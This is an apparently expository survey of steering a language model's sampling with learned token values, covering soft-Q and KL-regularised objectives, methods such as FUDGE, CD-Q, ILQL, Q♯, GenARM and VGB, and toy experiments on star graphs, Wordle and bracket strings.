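The value function for the chosen reward can't be computed without the base model, although the soft-Q reading makes steering look like the sum of two separate value functions, one for the base model's implicit reward and one for the chosen reward. Suppose the same two first tokens, A and B, have equal base probabilities, and the last token after either one has reward 1 or 0. The base model picks the token with reward 1 with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Let η = 0.2.

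Suppose someone ignores the base model and computes soft values for the payments alone. The value of A is

0.2 × log(exp(1/0.2) + exp(0)) = 1.001

B has the same value, because the same two payments are available after it. Adding equal values to the two logits leaves the odds at 50:50. The correct values weight each payment by its base probability:

Q*(A) = 0.2 × log(0.01 exp(5) + 0.99) = 0.18

Q*(B) = 0.2 × log(0.9 exp(5) + 0.1) = 0.98

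With these values, the steered model writes B about 98% of the time. The methods agree about the last token, where the values are simply the payments, so the whole difference comes from the first:

| Values added | Writes B | Expected reward | Divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Computed without the base model | 50% | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.58 |
| Q* | 98% | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

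Using the separately computed values gives less reward and more divergence from the base model. The model writes A half the time and must then raise the probability of the rewarded token from 1% to 60%. The base-policy value Q^ref avoids this mistake because it also comes from the base model's continuations. Its values of 0.01 for A and 0.9 for B would give B about 99% of the probability.

The size of the error depends on how closely the base model agrees with the policy that would be optimal for the reward alone. The reward-only policy picks the rewarded token 99.3% of the time after either letter. If each policy drew a last token independently, the two draws would match with probability 0.017 after A and 0.895 after B. The separate value of each letter is too high by η times the logarithm of one over this probability, which is 0.82 for A and 0.02 for B. The correct odds of B over A equal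 the ratio of the matching probabilities, about 54.

Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) had studied the same problem for robot arms in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They averaged the soft Q-functions of two tasks to get a policy for the average of the two rewards. They proved that the averaged Q-function is never lower than the true Q-function for the combined task. It can be too high, by at most the divergence between the two policies accumulated along the worst possible path. Addition therefore works well where the policies agree or where one has no strong preference.

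Haarnoja and colleagues tested policies that were well suited to being combined. In simulation, they combined a policy that pushed a cylinder to a given horizontal position with one that pushed it to a given vertical position. The combined policy left the cylinder 0.11 units from the bottom-left target on average, the same as a policy trained directly on that target. On a real arm, a policy for stacking Lego blocks hit an obstacle in all ten attempts and succeeded in three. Combined with a policy for avoiding the obstacle, it succeeded in all ten without a collision. Avoiding the obstacle still left the arm free to stack the blocks. Haarnoja and colleagues also point out that two deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical. A language model is often nearly certain of its next token, so a reward that favours a different token can create the large divergence that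 is unfavourable for steering.

In an appendix, Blondel and colleagues work out the exact correction. With a reference model, the amount to add to each base logit is

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E_ref[exp(q(sa, b))]

where the average is over the base model's next token b. Apart from the temperature, this is the recursion for Q*, and the base model appears inside every future value. The problem arises only for partly written texts. For complete texts, as Dai and Du explain, adding two scores multiplies the corresponding unnormalised distributions, so log π_ref(y) + r(y)/η is exactly right. A token's score has to summarise many complete texts at once, and the sum over those texts doesn't separate into a part for the base model and a part for the reward.

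### The base model as a prior

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation is the wrong framework for this problem. Without a divergence penalty, the optimal policy generates only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts that tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and an exhaustive search. The penalty prevents it, and they derive the penalty from Bayes' rule. The distribution that maximises J is the posterior when the base model is the prior and exp(r/η) is the weight of the evidence.

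In the complaint example at η = 0.5, a helpful reply gets exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times the weight of an unhelpful one. The base model writes helpful replies 41% of the time, and multiplying the odds by 7.4 raises that to 84%. For a single token a, exp(Q*(s, a)/η) is the average of exp(r/η) over everything the base model might write after a, so it measures how strongly the evidence supports that token. The steering rule is then Bayes' rule for a single token, with the base model as the prior. Values computed without the base model fail because they leave out what the base model is likely to write next.

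*RL with KL penalties* argues for its framework by comparing methods. Reward maximisation without a divergence penalty degenerates. Generative Distributional Control, which minimises the divergence from the target in the opposite direction, gets comparable results even though it is not equivalent to maximising a reward. Korbak and colleagues infer that minimising the divergence explains the success, and that "reinforcement learning" is only a redescription. One can write the penalised objective as an expected reward, but that reward, r + η(log π_ref − log π), depends on the policy being trained. The paper classes decoding-time methods as ways to sample from the posterior.

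Nobody disputes the underlying equivalence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines and notes that the proof is mathematically the standard justification for variational inference, a way of approximating posteriors. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the vocabularies of both reinforcement learning and Bayesian inference. It calls the optimal policy a posterior and computes it from the prior's Q-values, using the base model to weight the values of the next tokens.

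The facts determine the strength of ordinary evidence, but here a developer sets the strength of the "evidence" by choosing η. *RL with KL penalties* acknowledges that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on such settings. The view also doesn't explain a 2022 observation that reward rises roughly with the square root of the divergence during fine-tuning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which analyses the safety of models trained to predict, says that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence. They can increase the reward that the developer measures without producing any more of what the developer wants. The posterior describes the best possible policy, which a training run may not reach. Steering has less room for this error because the sampler uses the base model's exact probabilities at every token and approximates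 only the values.

For a model trained only to predict text, interpreting the logits as a prior also has testable consequences. If the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.3, one can check how often that word follows in similar texts. The claim that the logits are optimal for some unspecified reward can't be tested this way, because there is always a reward that makes them optimal.

### Models already trained on a reward

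The soft-Q reading is more informative when the fixed model was itself trained with reinforcement learning. Blondel and colleagues describe such training as copying the optimal distribution for a chosen reward into a next-token model. If π₀ is the model before training and the training fully succeeds, the new logits are log π₀ + Q*/η, up to a constant in each context, where Q* gives the values for the reward chosen before training.

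If a developer had trained the complaint model this way at η = 0.5, the probabilities of "unable", "sorry" and "checking" would have changed from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.38, 0.51 and 0.12. Multiplying the logarithm of each token's ratio of new to old probability by 0.5 gives the advantages, Q* − V*, of −0.23, 0.26 and 0.07, which rank the tokens correctly. The new model's log-probabilities alone would rank "checking" last, although its value is the second highest, because they still include the original model's low probability for it.

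*TreeBoN* (2024) scores unfinished replies with this kind of ratio, taken from a model trained on human preferences. It repeats Rafailov and colleagues' finding that reward shaping does not change the log-ratio between two models, so the ratio avoids the ambiguity of the recovered reward. However, the ratio estimates advantages only if the later training came close to the optimum for a known penalty.

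### One formula under both readings

The two readings lead to the same steering rule because their objectives are equal for every policy:

E_π[r] − η KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[r + η log π_ref] + η H(π)

The left side of the identity is the prior reading. The right side is the soft-Q reading, in which the temperature times the base model's log-probability is a second reward. The identity follows from expanding the divergence, and it holds for every policy, not only the best one. Dai and Du state more generally that a model's score can always absorb the logarithm of a base distribution. They prefer to keep the two separate when a good base distribution is available, but only for convenience.

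The two readings therefore predict the same steered outputs. Both give B 98% of the probability in the two-letter example, and under both, the 50:50 result comes from values that did not account for the base model. If steering raises the reward, the added values were accurate enough for that base model, while a failure may mean that they were inaccurate or that η was badly chosen. Neither outcome is evidence for one reading over the other. Distinguishing them requires comparing the base logits with something other than the texts' own likelihood, such as whether an answer is correct. This is the aim of experiments that use a model's logits as values.

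## How the token values are learned and applied

Steering needs values for unfinished texts, but only finished texts have rewards. Some training methods copy a text's final reward back to all its earlier tokens. Others compute the value at one token from the network's own estimates at later tokens. The methods also differ in how the training texts are sourced and completed. These choices affect whether the network learns Q^ref, Q* or something else.

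### Predicting the outcome from every prefix

Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, used an ordinary classifier. Each training text is labeled 1 if it has a desired property, such as formality, and 0 if it doesn't. A text of n tokens gives n training examples, one for each prefix (the text up to a given token), and each prefix gets the label of the complete text. The classifier therefore learns to predict whether an unfinished text will have the property once it is complete. In one poetry task, a line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables, "clear" would have come too early, and the steered model wrote "pretty clear".

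At each step, the sampler adds the logarithm of the classifier's probability to each candidate's logit. By Bayes' rule, this samples from the base model's distribution over texts that have the property. In the complaint example, the probabilities become 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, the values that KL-optimal steering approaches as η goes to zero. Yang and Klein point out that a multiplier would adjust the steering strength, but they left it out because the result would no longer follow from Bayes' rule.

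The result is exact only if the base model generated the training texts. A classifier trained on human writing would predict what happens when a person finishes the text. For the poetry task, Yang and Klein sampled 10 million texts from GPT2-Medium, which was also their base model. They trained separate classifiers for metre, rhyme and sentence ending and added the three log-probabilities, partly to show that the method can combine constraints. This sum is correct if the three properties are independent given the prefix, as they assumed.

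### Learning the base model's average reward

Mudgal and colleagues extended this approach to numerical rewards under the name CD-FUDGE. The base model writes replies to a set of prompts, and the reward function scores them. A network V_θ then minimises the squared error

½ (V_θ(s) − r)²

over every prefix s of every reply, where r is the reply's final reward. The best prediction under squared error is the average of r over all replies that pass through s. Since the base model wrote them, that average is the base-policy value. At decoding time, the sampler adds λV_θ(sa) to the logit of token a, so the value itself enters the sum and not its logarithm.

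Single outcomes are noisy targets. The value of "I am" in the complaint example is 0.41, but each training reply supplies either 0 or 1. Mudgal and colleagues' second method, CD-Q, replaces the outcome with an average over the base model's next tokens:

target(s) = sum over a of π_ref(a | s) V_θ(sa)

The target is the actual reward only when the text is finished. If the network's values for the three continuations were correct, the target for "I am" would be 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41, with no sampling noise. Early in training those values are wrong, and the errors pass into the targets for earlier tokens. Each update treats the target as a fixed number, even though the network produced it.

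CD-Q can learn from texts that the base model didn't write, because its training computes the average from the base model's probabilities, so the training program needs access to them. When Mudgal and colleagues used the CD-Q and CD-FUDGE networks to predict the lengths of finished replies, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier.

Value Augmented Sampling, from Han and colleagues, uses a target between these two, taken from a standard algorithm called TD(λ). The target is a weighted average of the final reward and the network's own estimates at each later token in the sampled text. Each further token multiplies the weight by a constant λ (unrelated to guidance strength), which was 0.95 in most of their experiments. The final reward then gets about 38% of the weight when 20 tokens are left to write, and 0.6% when 100 are left. Setting λ to 1 would give CD-FUDGE's target, and setting it to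 0 would use only the estimate at the next token. In a summarisation test, 0 did slightly worse than their usual setting.

Han and colleagues also measured how much the accuracy of the values matters. They had the base model finish each partial answer ten times and took the average reward as the correct value. Enlarging the training set from 32,000 to 96,000 examples cut the value network's mean squared error from 0.85 to 0.68, and the steered model's reward rose from 0.29 to 0.41.

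### Learning from the best continuations in a dataset

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL; Snell and colleagues, 2022) learns from a fixed set of texts with rewards, and the texts can come from any source. Its network was GPT-2 small with three additional output layers, or heads. Two heads independently predict Q for every token in the vocabulary, and the third predicts V for the text so far. Training uses squared error to move Q(s, a) towards the immediate reward plus V(sa).

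The loss for V is lopsided. Where the Q-value of a token in the data is above V(s), the squared error has weight τ. Where it is below, the weight is 1 − τ. The number that minimises this loss is an expectile. Suppose that the three tokens in the complaint example occur in the data as often as in the base model's output. With their values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, V would be:

| τ | V |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
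| 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 |

At τ = 0.5, the expectile is the ordinary average. As τ rises, the expectile approaches 0.8, the value of the best token. V feeds into the Q-value one token earlier, so repeated updates carry the near-best outcome back towards the start of the text. Tokens that never occur in the data don't enter the loss for V. ILQL therefore estimates the reward of choosing well among continuations the dataset contains.

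Snell and colleagues give an example similar to the two-branch one, in which positive film reviews mostly begin with "The movie was" but the best ones begin with "The movie wasn't". ILQL can favour the second opening even though the first has the higher average reward.

A procedure that looks for high values also tends to pick out overestimates, so the loss for V uses the lower of the two Q heads' predictions. To correct the erroneous values of very unlikely tokens, a conservatism term adds a small multiple, α, of the following loss:

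−log [exp(Q(s, a)) / sum over b of exp(Q(s, b))]

where a is the token that occurs in the data. This is the ordinary next-token training loss with Q-values in place of logits. It raises the Q-values of observed tokens and lowers the others. ILQL's Q-values are thus partly a measure of how common a token is, and would favour common tokens even if every text earned the same reward. Snell and colleagues found that sampling from these Q-values alone required careful tuning of α. Once they added λ(Q − V) to the logits of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, almost any small α worked.

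Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, replaced the conservatism term with a penalty on the divergence between the steered policy and the base model. The penalty suits tasks with few human-written examples. They got better results by using ILQL to rank replies than by using it to steer tokens. To rank replies, they had the base model write several complete ones and used the value network to pick one. Their models were small, with 82 million and 355 million parameters.

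### Learning the whole reward distribution

The KL-optimal value requires the average of exp(r/η), which is awkward to learn directly. At η = 0.1, a reward of 1 becomes a target of about 22,000 while a reward of 0 becomes 1. In Q♯, Zhou and colleagues train the network to predict the probability of each possible reward if the base model finishes the text. For a reward of 0 or 1, it outputs one success probability p and minimises

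−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

For other rewards, the method divides the reward range into bins and predicts a probability for each bin. The closed form for Q* then turns these probabilities into token values. The probabilities don't depend on the guidance strength η, so one trained network works for every value of η.

The training data accumulate over several rounds:

1. The base model writes 16 solutions to each training problem. Zhou and colleagues drop problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, and train a first network on the rest.
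2. The steered model begins new solutions, and at a randomly chosen token the base model takes over and finishes them.
3. Every prefix from that token on becomes a training example, labelled with the final reward.
4. A new network trains from scratch on the data from all rounds.

The steered model writes the beginnings because the values will be applied to text like its own, which may be rare in the base model's output. The base model has to write the endings because the formula for Q* uses the rewards those endings receive. CD-FUDGE and Value Augmented Sampling train only on texts the base model wrote from start to finish, so their values may be less accurate during steering.

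For rewards of 0 or 1, Q♯ adds log[1 + p(exp(1/η) − 1)] to a token's logit, where p is the token's success probability. At η = 0.1, this is 9.78 for "sorry" (p = 0.8) and 8.39 for "unable" (p = 0.2), a difference of 1.39. FUDGE adds log p, which also gives a difference of 1.39. On problems with right and wrong answers, Q♯ at this setting therefore applies almost the same rule as FUDGE, except to tokens with a success probability near or below 1 in 22,000. The two methods still differ in their training data and networks. Steering with Q^ref at the same η would add 8 and 2, which multiplies the odds of "sorry" over "unable" by about 400, compared with 4 for Q♯ and FUDGE. This difference helps to explain why Q♯ diverged less from the base model than Q^ref steering did in Zhou and colleagues' mathematics trials.

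Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of the method by changing them one at a time. The base models were Llama 3 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 8B for MATH, a set of school competition problems. The figures are the percentages of validation problems solved with one sample:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| One round of the full method | 82.3 | 67.4 |
| Train on one prefix per solution | 80.5 | 64.5 |
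| Squared error in place of the distributional loss | 81.4 | 65.4 |
| Score the whole vocabulary in one call | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Two rounds of the full method | 83.5 | 68.5 |

Every design choice helped on both datasets, and training on all prefixes helped most. A third round did not improve results much. But the differences are small. The GSM8K validation set has about 750 problems, so each percentage has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points. Comparing versions on the same problems reduces that uncertainty, but a gap of 0.9 points on one dataset is still weak evidence.

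### Reward models that score every next token

The methods so far learn from numerical rewards. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, trained on pairs of replies in which one was preferred to the other. Their reward model is a second language model, π_r, and the reward of a reply is its log-probability under π_r, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The training loss is

−log σ(β_r [log π_r(preferred reply) − log π_r(rejected reply)])

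where σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability, and β_r is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Like any language model, π_r scores the whole vocabulary in one pass. The sampler adds λ log π_r(a | s) to each base logit.

GenARM's training compares only the total scores of complete replies, and π_r determines how each total is divided among the tokens. Unlike a value function, these token scores don't predict the reward from later text. If the data covered every possible reply, π_r would give each reply a probability proportional to exp(r/β_r), which doesn't depend on the base model. The token scores would then have the same flaw as the values computed without the base model, which left the odds at 50:50 in the two-letter example.

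Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can represent any reward for complete replies, up to a constant for each prompt. They conclude that GenARM can guide a model to any distribution that an ordinary reward model can. The proof applies to the formula that reweights complete replies, but the sampler reweights and normalises one token at a time, which generally gives a different distribution even with the same rewards.

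In practice, preference data cover a tiny fraction of possible replies, so the scores also depend on the model that training started from. For their main comparison, Xu and colleagues started π_r as a copy of the base model. Before any preference training, guidance at λ = 1 would square the base probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. In the complaint example, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 would become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of 0.5. Some of this sharpening may survive training, so a gain from GenARM could come partly from less random sampling.

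Later work keeps this form of reward and applies it to several objectives at once. GenARM trains one reward model per objective and adds their weighted scores. *PARM* (2025) instead trains a single model whose parameters change with the user's weights on the objectives. *UniARM* (2026) again defines the reward as a sum of token log-probabilities.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Source of training texts | Added to each logit | What the network estimates |
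|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | Base model | log p | Q^ref for a 0/1 reward |
| CD-FUDGE | Base model | λV(sa) | Q^ref |
| CD-Q | Any | λV(sa) | Q^ref |
| Value Augmented Sampling | Base model | λV(sa) | Q^ref |
| ILQL | Fixed dataset | λ(Q − V) | Near-best reward among continuations in the data |
| Q♯ | Steered model, then base model | Q*/η | Reward distribution, which gives Q* |
| GenARM | Preference pairs | λ log π_r | Token shares of a whole-reply reward |

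### One call for the vocabulary or one per candidate

A value network can take the text so far and output a value for every possible next token, which needs one call per step. It can also take the text with one candidate token appended and output a single value, but a naive version of this design needs one call for every token in the vocabulary at each step.

A network that outputs values for all tokens at once takes less compute than one that reads each candidate token as input, but it is harder to train. Han and colleagues tried the first design with a Llama-2 7B network that output 32,000 values. Each token had its own output weights, and rare tokens appeared too seldom in the training data for their weights to become accurate. A network that reads the candidate as input uses the same output weights for all tokens and already has a representation of each one from pre-training.

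Several of Han and colleagues' tests support this explanation. Results improved a great deal when they steered only the tokens that the base model ranked highest. The cutoff made little difference up to 2,000 tokens, but results worsened beyond that. Computing training targets from the whole vocabulary's Q-values worked much worse than using only the sampled token. CD-Q's target is also an average over the whole vocabulary, so it may have the same weakness, although they didn't test CD-Q. Results also improved when they split the output into V and an advantage that started at zero, which gave rare tokens the average value by default. No version matched the network that scored candidates separately. In Zhou and colleagues' ablation, the same comparison gave a gap of only about one point.

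Among the methods that score candidates separately, FUDGE scores only the base model's top 200 tokens and Q♯ only its top 20. Value Augmented Sampling gives the unscored tokens the average value of the scored ones. Leaving their logits unchanged would give them a value of zero. If the scored tokens had values near −3, then at λ = 2 every unscored token would become about 400 times more probable relative to the scored ones. Han and colleagues got considerably worse results without the average.

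They estimate the computation for a text of T tokens as T²(m + kn), where m and n are the amounts of computation per token for the base model and the value network, and k is the number of candidates. If both networks have 7 billion parameters and k is 20, steering takes about 21 times as much computation as the base model alone. A value network with 1 billion parameters reduces this to about 4 times. Choosing the best of 128 complete replies with a reward model of 0.78 billion parameters takes about 142 times as much as the base model alone. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts the added computation for scoring k candidates with a reward model at nearly k-fold.

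Much of that work processes the same text repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues avoid this repetition by placing all 20 candidates after the text in a single input and blocking each candidate from attending to the others. One additional pass per step then gives exactly the same values as 20 separate calls.

Elapsed time can also grow much less than computation, since a graphics processor handles many candidates in parallel. Xu and colleagues timed the generation of 128 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter base model and a reward model of the same size. GenARM took 7.3 seconds, and ARGS, an earlier method that applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished texts, took 7.7 seconds. Transfer-Q took 131 seconds because it has the base model write 20 more tokens after each of ten candidates before scoring them. A trained value function avoids this delay because it learns to look ahead during training.

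Scoring candidates separately also works when access to the base model is limited. To steer GPT-3.5, Han and colleagues requested the scores of the five most likely next tokens from OpenAI's service, added values from a 1-billion-parameter network to them, and chose the token with the highest total.

### Selecting blocks of text

In Mudgal and colleagues' version of blockwise selection, the base model writes K independent continuations of M tokens each, and the sampler keeps the one that the value network scores highest. It repeats this until the chosen block ends the text. If one block covers the whole reply, this is the best-of-K method, which Sodhi and colleagues used when they ranked replies with ILQL.

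With K = 4 and M = 32, a 128-token reply needs only 16 value scores, but the base model has to generate 512 tokens, the same number as best-of-K with four replies. Blockwise selection can show the reader the first 32 tokens as soon as it has chosen them, while best-of-K has to finish every reply first. Blockwise selection can also need fewer samples. With reply length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues matched best-of-50 using blocks with K = 6.

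The rule has no guidance-strength parameter. Only the order of the scores matters, so a network that spreads the values too far apart but ranks them correctly leads to the same choices as an accurate one. Selection can make a block at most K times as probable as it was under the base model, because the block must appear among the K samples to be chosen. A continuation with a probability of 1% has about a 4% chance of appearing among four samples, however high its value. Tokenwise guidance has no such limit and can make a rare token almost certain.

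K and M together control the divergence from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues use an upper bound of log K − (K − 1)/K per block. For K = 4 this is 0.64 per block, so the bound for a 128-token reply is 2.5 with 32-token blocks and 10.2 with 8-token blocks. In their tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between win rate and divergence. They didn't try blocks longer than 32 tokens because the efficiency advantage over best-of-K would disappear.

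## Controlled tests in small problems with known answers

When a steered model gives a bad answer, the base model may have given the right token almost no probability, or the value function may have scored that token too low. These faults are hard to tell apart in ordinary text, because nobody knows the true value of a token. In puzzles and artificial languages, researchers can work out the right choice at every step and see which fault caused the bad answer.

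### Finding a path through a star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the star-graph task in 2024 to support their argument that next-token training is short-sighted. A star graph has a central node from which d separate paths run outwards. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order and names the centre and the node at the end of one path. The model has to write the path between them. With centre 7 and goal 91, the edges might form these three paths:

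- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3
- 7 → 55 → 18 → 91
- 7 → 26 → 63 → 8

The only hard part of the answer is choosing 55, because the model must trace the path back from 91 through the shuffled list. Once 55 is in the text, the model only has to look up the edge that leaves 55 to find 18.

During next-token training the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it soon learns to do these lookups. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the lookups predict every node except the first, which leaves only one token per example to teach the search. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) explains that the model then memorises the first node for each training graph, and that on a new graph it picks a random neighbour of the centre and follows that path to its end, so it is right 1/d of the time.

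Zhou and colleagues reproduced this failure with GPT-2 models trained on 200,000 random graphs and their correct paths. The models were nearly perfect on those graphs. On new graphs with d paths, they scored 1/d, which is 50% for two paths, 33% for three and 20% for five. Zhou and colleagues then tried to repair the models using another 200,000 graphs.

REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights to make rewarded answers more probable, left accuracy at 1/d or lower. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, here a correct path and a wrong one sampled from the model, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities. The gap widened, but both paths became less probable, and accuracy fell to 0 on the three-path and five-path graphs. RPO, a variant of DPO that avoids this collapse, did no better than 1/d. Q♯ and Controlled Decoding,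 which add values to the logits and leave the weights unchanged, came close to 100%. *PITA* later repeated the comparison and also found that value-based methods did well on every size of graph.

An added value can correct the model because only one decision is wrong. If the first node is right, the base model reliably finishes the path, so the right node has a value of 1 and the others 0. With five equally probable nodes and η = 0.1, steering raises the probability of the right one from 20% to 99.98%. No uncertainty remains after the first choice, unlike in the two-branch counterexample, so Q^ref equals Q* and Controlled Decoding does as well as Q♯.

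The value network also has an easier problem to learn. It takes a partial or complete path and predicts whether it leads to the goal. For a complete path, it only has to check the last node. For a path one node short, it has to find one edge, and so on back to the first node. The network may learn the search in stages from these easier cases, although the experiment doesn't test that. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a Transformer has difficulty unlearning the shortcut. DPO and RPO used the same pairs of paths as the value network, so extra data can't explain why they did worse. But the comparison changes both the network being trained and its training target, and Zhou and colleagues report only one learning rate per method, so other updates to the weights might still have worked.

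On new graphs, the base logits did not favour the node that leads to the goal. Read as soft Q-values, they ranked the paths by something unrelated to success. The logits may still have differed between nodes, since a model that strongly favoured an arbitrary node would also score 1/d. However, moderate guidance can't make the model choose a token that has almost no probability, so the near-perfect steered accuracy suggests that the base model usually gave the right node more than a negligible probability.

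A perfect next-token predictor, as in Blondel and colleagues' result, would give 55 all the probability, but GPT-2 was far from perfect on new graphs. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) changes the training text instead of the architecture. It adds part of the later path as a subgoal, which gives the model a stronger learning signal for the early choice.

### Misleading averages in Wordle

In the star graph, the base model was at fault. Snell and colleagues built a test in which the training data mislead the value function. They used Wordle, a game in which the player has six guesses to find a hidden five-letter word. After each guess, the game marks which letters are in the word and which are in the right place. Each wrong guess costs one point. The training games came from three policies:

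- The strong policy, with 9% of the games, always guesses the word that yields the most information.
- The adversarial policy, with 45.5%, copies the strong policy's first two guesses and then keeps repeating those two words.
- The moderate policy, with 45.5%, guesses a random word half the time and otherwise picks a random word that fits the known letters.

Only about 17% of the games that begin with the strong opening continue well. If, for illustration, the strong policy scores −3, the adversarial policy −6 and the moderate policy −4.5, the average score after the strong opening is about −5.5. A value function that predicts average outcomes therefore rates the moderate policy's first guesses higher. Snell and colleagues call this single-step improvement, because the method evaluates the play in the dataset and then improves on it once. The method will avoid the repeated words at the third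 guess, where the value function rates them low, but by then it has already chosen the worse opening.

ILQL gives more weight to the better continuations. In this illustration, its value for the position after the strong opening is −5.5 at τ = 0.5, −5.1 at τ = 0.7 and −4.1 at τ = 0.9. Only the last is above −4.5. Training passes that value back to the first two guesses, so the strong opening ranks higher if τ is high enough.

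The single-step baseline was ILQL with τ = 0.5 and the other training settings unchanged, which isolates the effect of τ. As Snell and colleagues had predicted, ILQL tended to give higher Q-values to the strong opening, while the baseline tended to give higher Q-values to the moderate policy's guesses. This part of the experiment compared Q-values, not the scores of finished games.

They also trained on 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. The posts showed only the coloured marks, so Snell and colleagues filled in words that fitted them. The average scores were:

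| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all games | −2.61 |
| Fine-tuning on the best games | −2.38 |
| Single-step values | −2.23 |
| ILQL | −2.13 |
| Strong policy | −1.75 |

Single-step values closed 44% of the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and the strong policy, and ILQL closed 56%. Repeated improvement helped, but single-step values alone provided most of the gain.

### Small errors at every token

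These two tasks depend on one or two decisions, but small value errors can build up over a long text. In the three-letter example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the distance from the target grows with the size of the error times the square root of the text's length, and a tokenwise sampler can't undo a token it has already chosen.

Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler called VGB, which can delete the latest token. Let W(s) be the estimated average of exp(r/η) when the base model finishes the text s. If the target is simply the base model's distribution over successful texts, W(s) is the estimated probability of success. At each step, the sampler chooses between these moves in proportion to their weights:

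- append token a, with weight π_ref(a | s) × W(sa)
- delete the last token, with weight W(s)

When the estimates are exact, the weights for appending add up to W(s), so the sampler deletes as often as it appends. The length of the text then follows a random walk, and reaching H tokens takes on the order of H² steps. Deletion becomes more likely when a text's continuations have a lower average estimate than the text itself. For example, if W(s) = 0.4 and the continuations average 0.1, the sampler deletes 80% of the time.

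The same estimate W(sa) sets the weight for adding token a and the weight for deleting it. If the estimate is too high, the sampler both adds and removes the token too often, and the two effects cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the finished texts converge to the target distribution if every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value and the sampler uses the exact reward for complete texts. Errors in the intermediate estimates then affect only the running time. In their experiments, the sampler stops at the first complete text, which is faster but can bias the result.

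One test of VGB delays the evidence of a mistake by one token. The base model writes bits in blocks of four or five. All but the last bit of a block are random, and the last is 1 if the earlier ones include an odd number of 1s. A text succeeds if every block ends in 0. The value network quickly learns that a block ending in 1 has failed, but it is slow to learn whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Until it does, a tokenwise sampler in effect picks the second-to-last bit at random, and it would get ten blocks right about once in a thousand attempts. When the only possible continuation is a failure, VGB deletes the faulty bit and tries again. It found successful texts in less time than tokenwise guidance, and its advantage grew with the length of the text.

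Another task uses strings of balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small Transformer on strings with 80% square and 20% round brackets, then asked it to complete a prefix of 16 round ones. They trained a value network on 10,000 of its completions and drew 3,000 new completions with each sampler:

| Sampler | Correct | Distinct correct completions | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
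| Tokenwise guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Blockwise selection from 8 single tokens | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

The base model's score in the first row is low because it failed on an unusual prefix. Errors in the values caused the 42% of tokenwise guidance's completions that were wrong, since with exact values it would never choose a token that makes success impossible. VGB used the same values and avoided most of these wrong completions. Blockwise selection was slightly more accurate, but it kept producing the same few strings. Momentum makes the sampler less likely to reverse direction, which cut the number of steps by four fifths, but in a separate test on 12 prefixes it lost VGB's advantage in matching the target distribution.

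Rohatgi and colleagues also tried a task without a trained value function. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general-purpose model, had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and succeeded in only 6 of 10,000 unsteered attempts. In place of a learned value, they used zero for any text containing an "e" and α^(tokens remaining) for any other text, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. For tokenwise guidance, this amounts to banning every token containing an "e", whatever the α. The ban led to sentences such as "Vicky is having a party and wants to buy two hamburgars", because the sampler could no longer choose a different word after "hamburg".

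VGB can go back and choose again. If tokens without an "e" usually have 80% of the base model's probability but only 2% after "hamburg", then at α = 0.5 VGB would usually delete 38% of the time, but 96% of the time after "hamburg". Across the range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from tokenwise guidance, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability. Tokenwise guidance could also be slow. It once needed 148,251 steps for a 16-token text because almost every token the base model proposed contained an "e".

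VGB still needs informative value estimates. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which the estimates are almost perfect on average over the base model's texts but contain no information about the rare texts that steering should reach. No sampler that relies on those estimates can find the rare texts efficiently. This is another reason to also train the values on text from the steered model, as Q♯ does.

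### From small problems to large models

A toy problem can prove that a type of failure exists and identify its cause, but it can't show how common the failure is, because the designer decides how often the hard case occurs. Snell and colleagues chose the 9% share of strong games to expose the weakness of single-step methods, and they caution that real language tasks may not have this structure.

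*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) tested several training methods on star graphs with a fixed set of 200,000 examples. Two of the methods did worse than in earlier work, which the paper attributes to the earlier work generating new graphs for every batch. Zhou and colleagues' base models also learned from a fixed set of 200,000 examples, so their failure to search partly reflects limited data.

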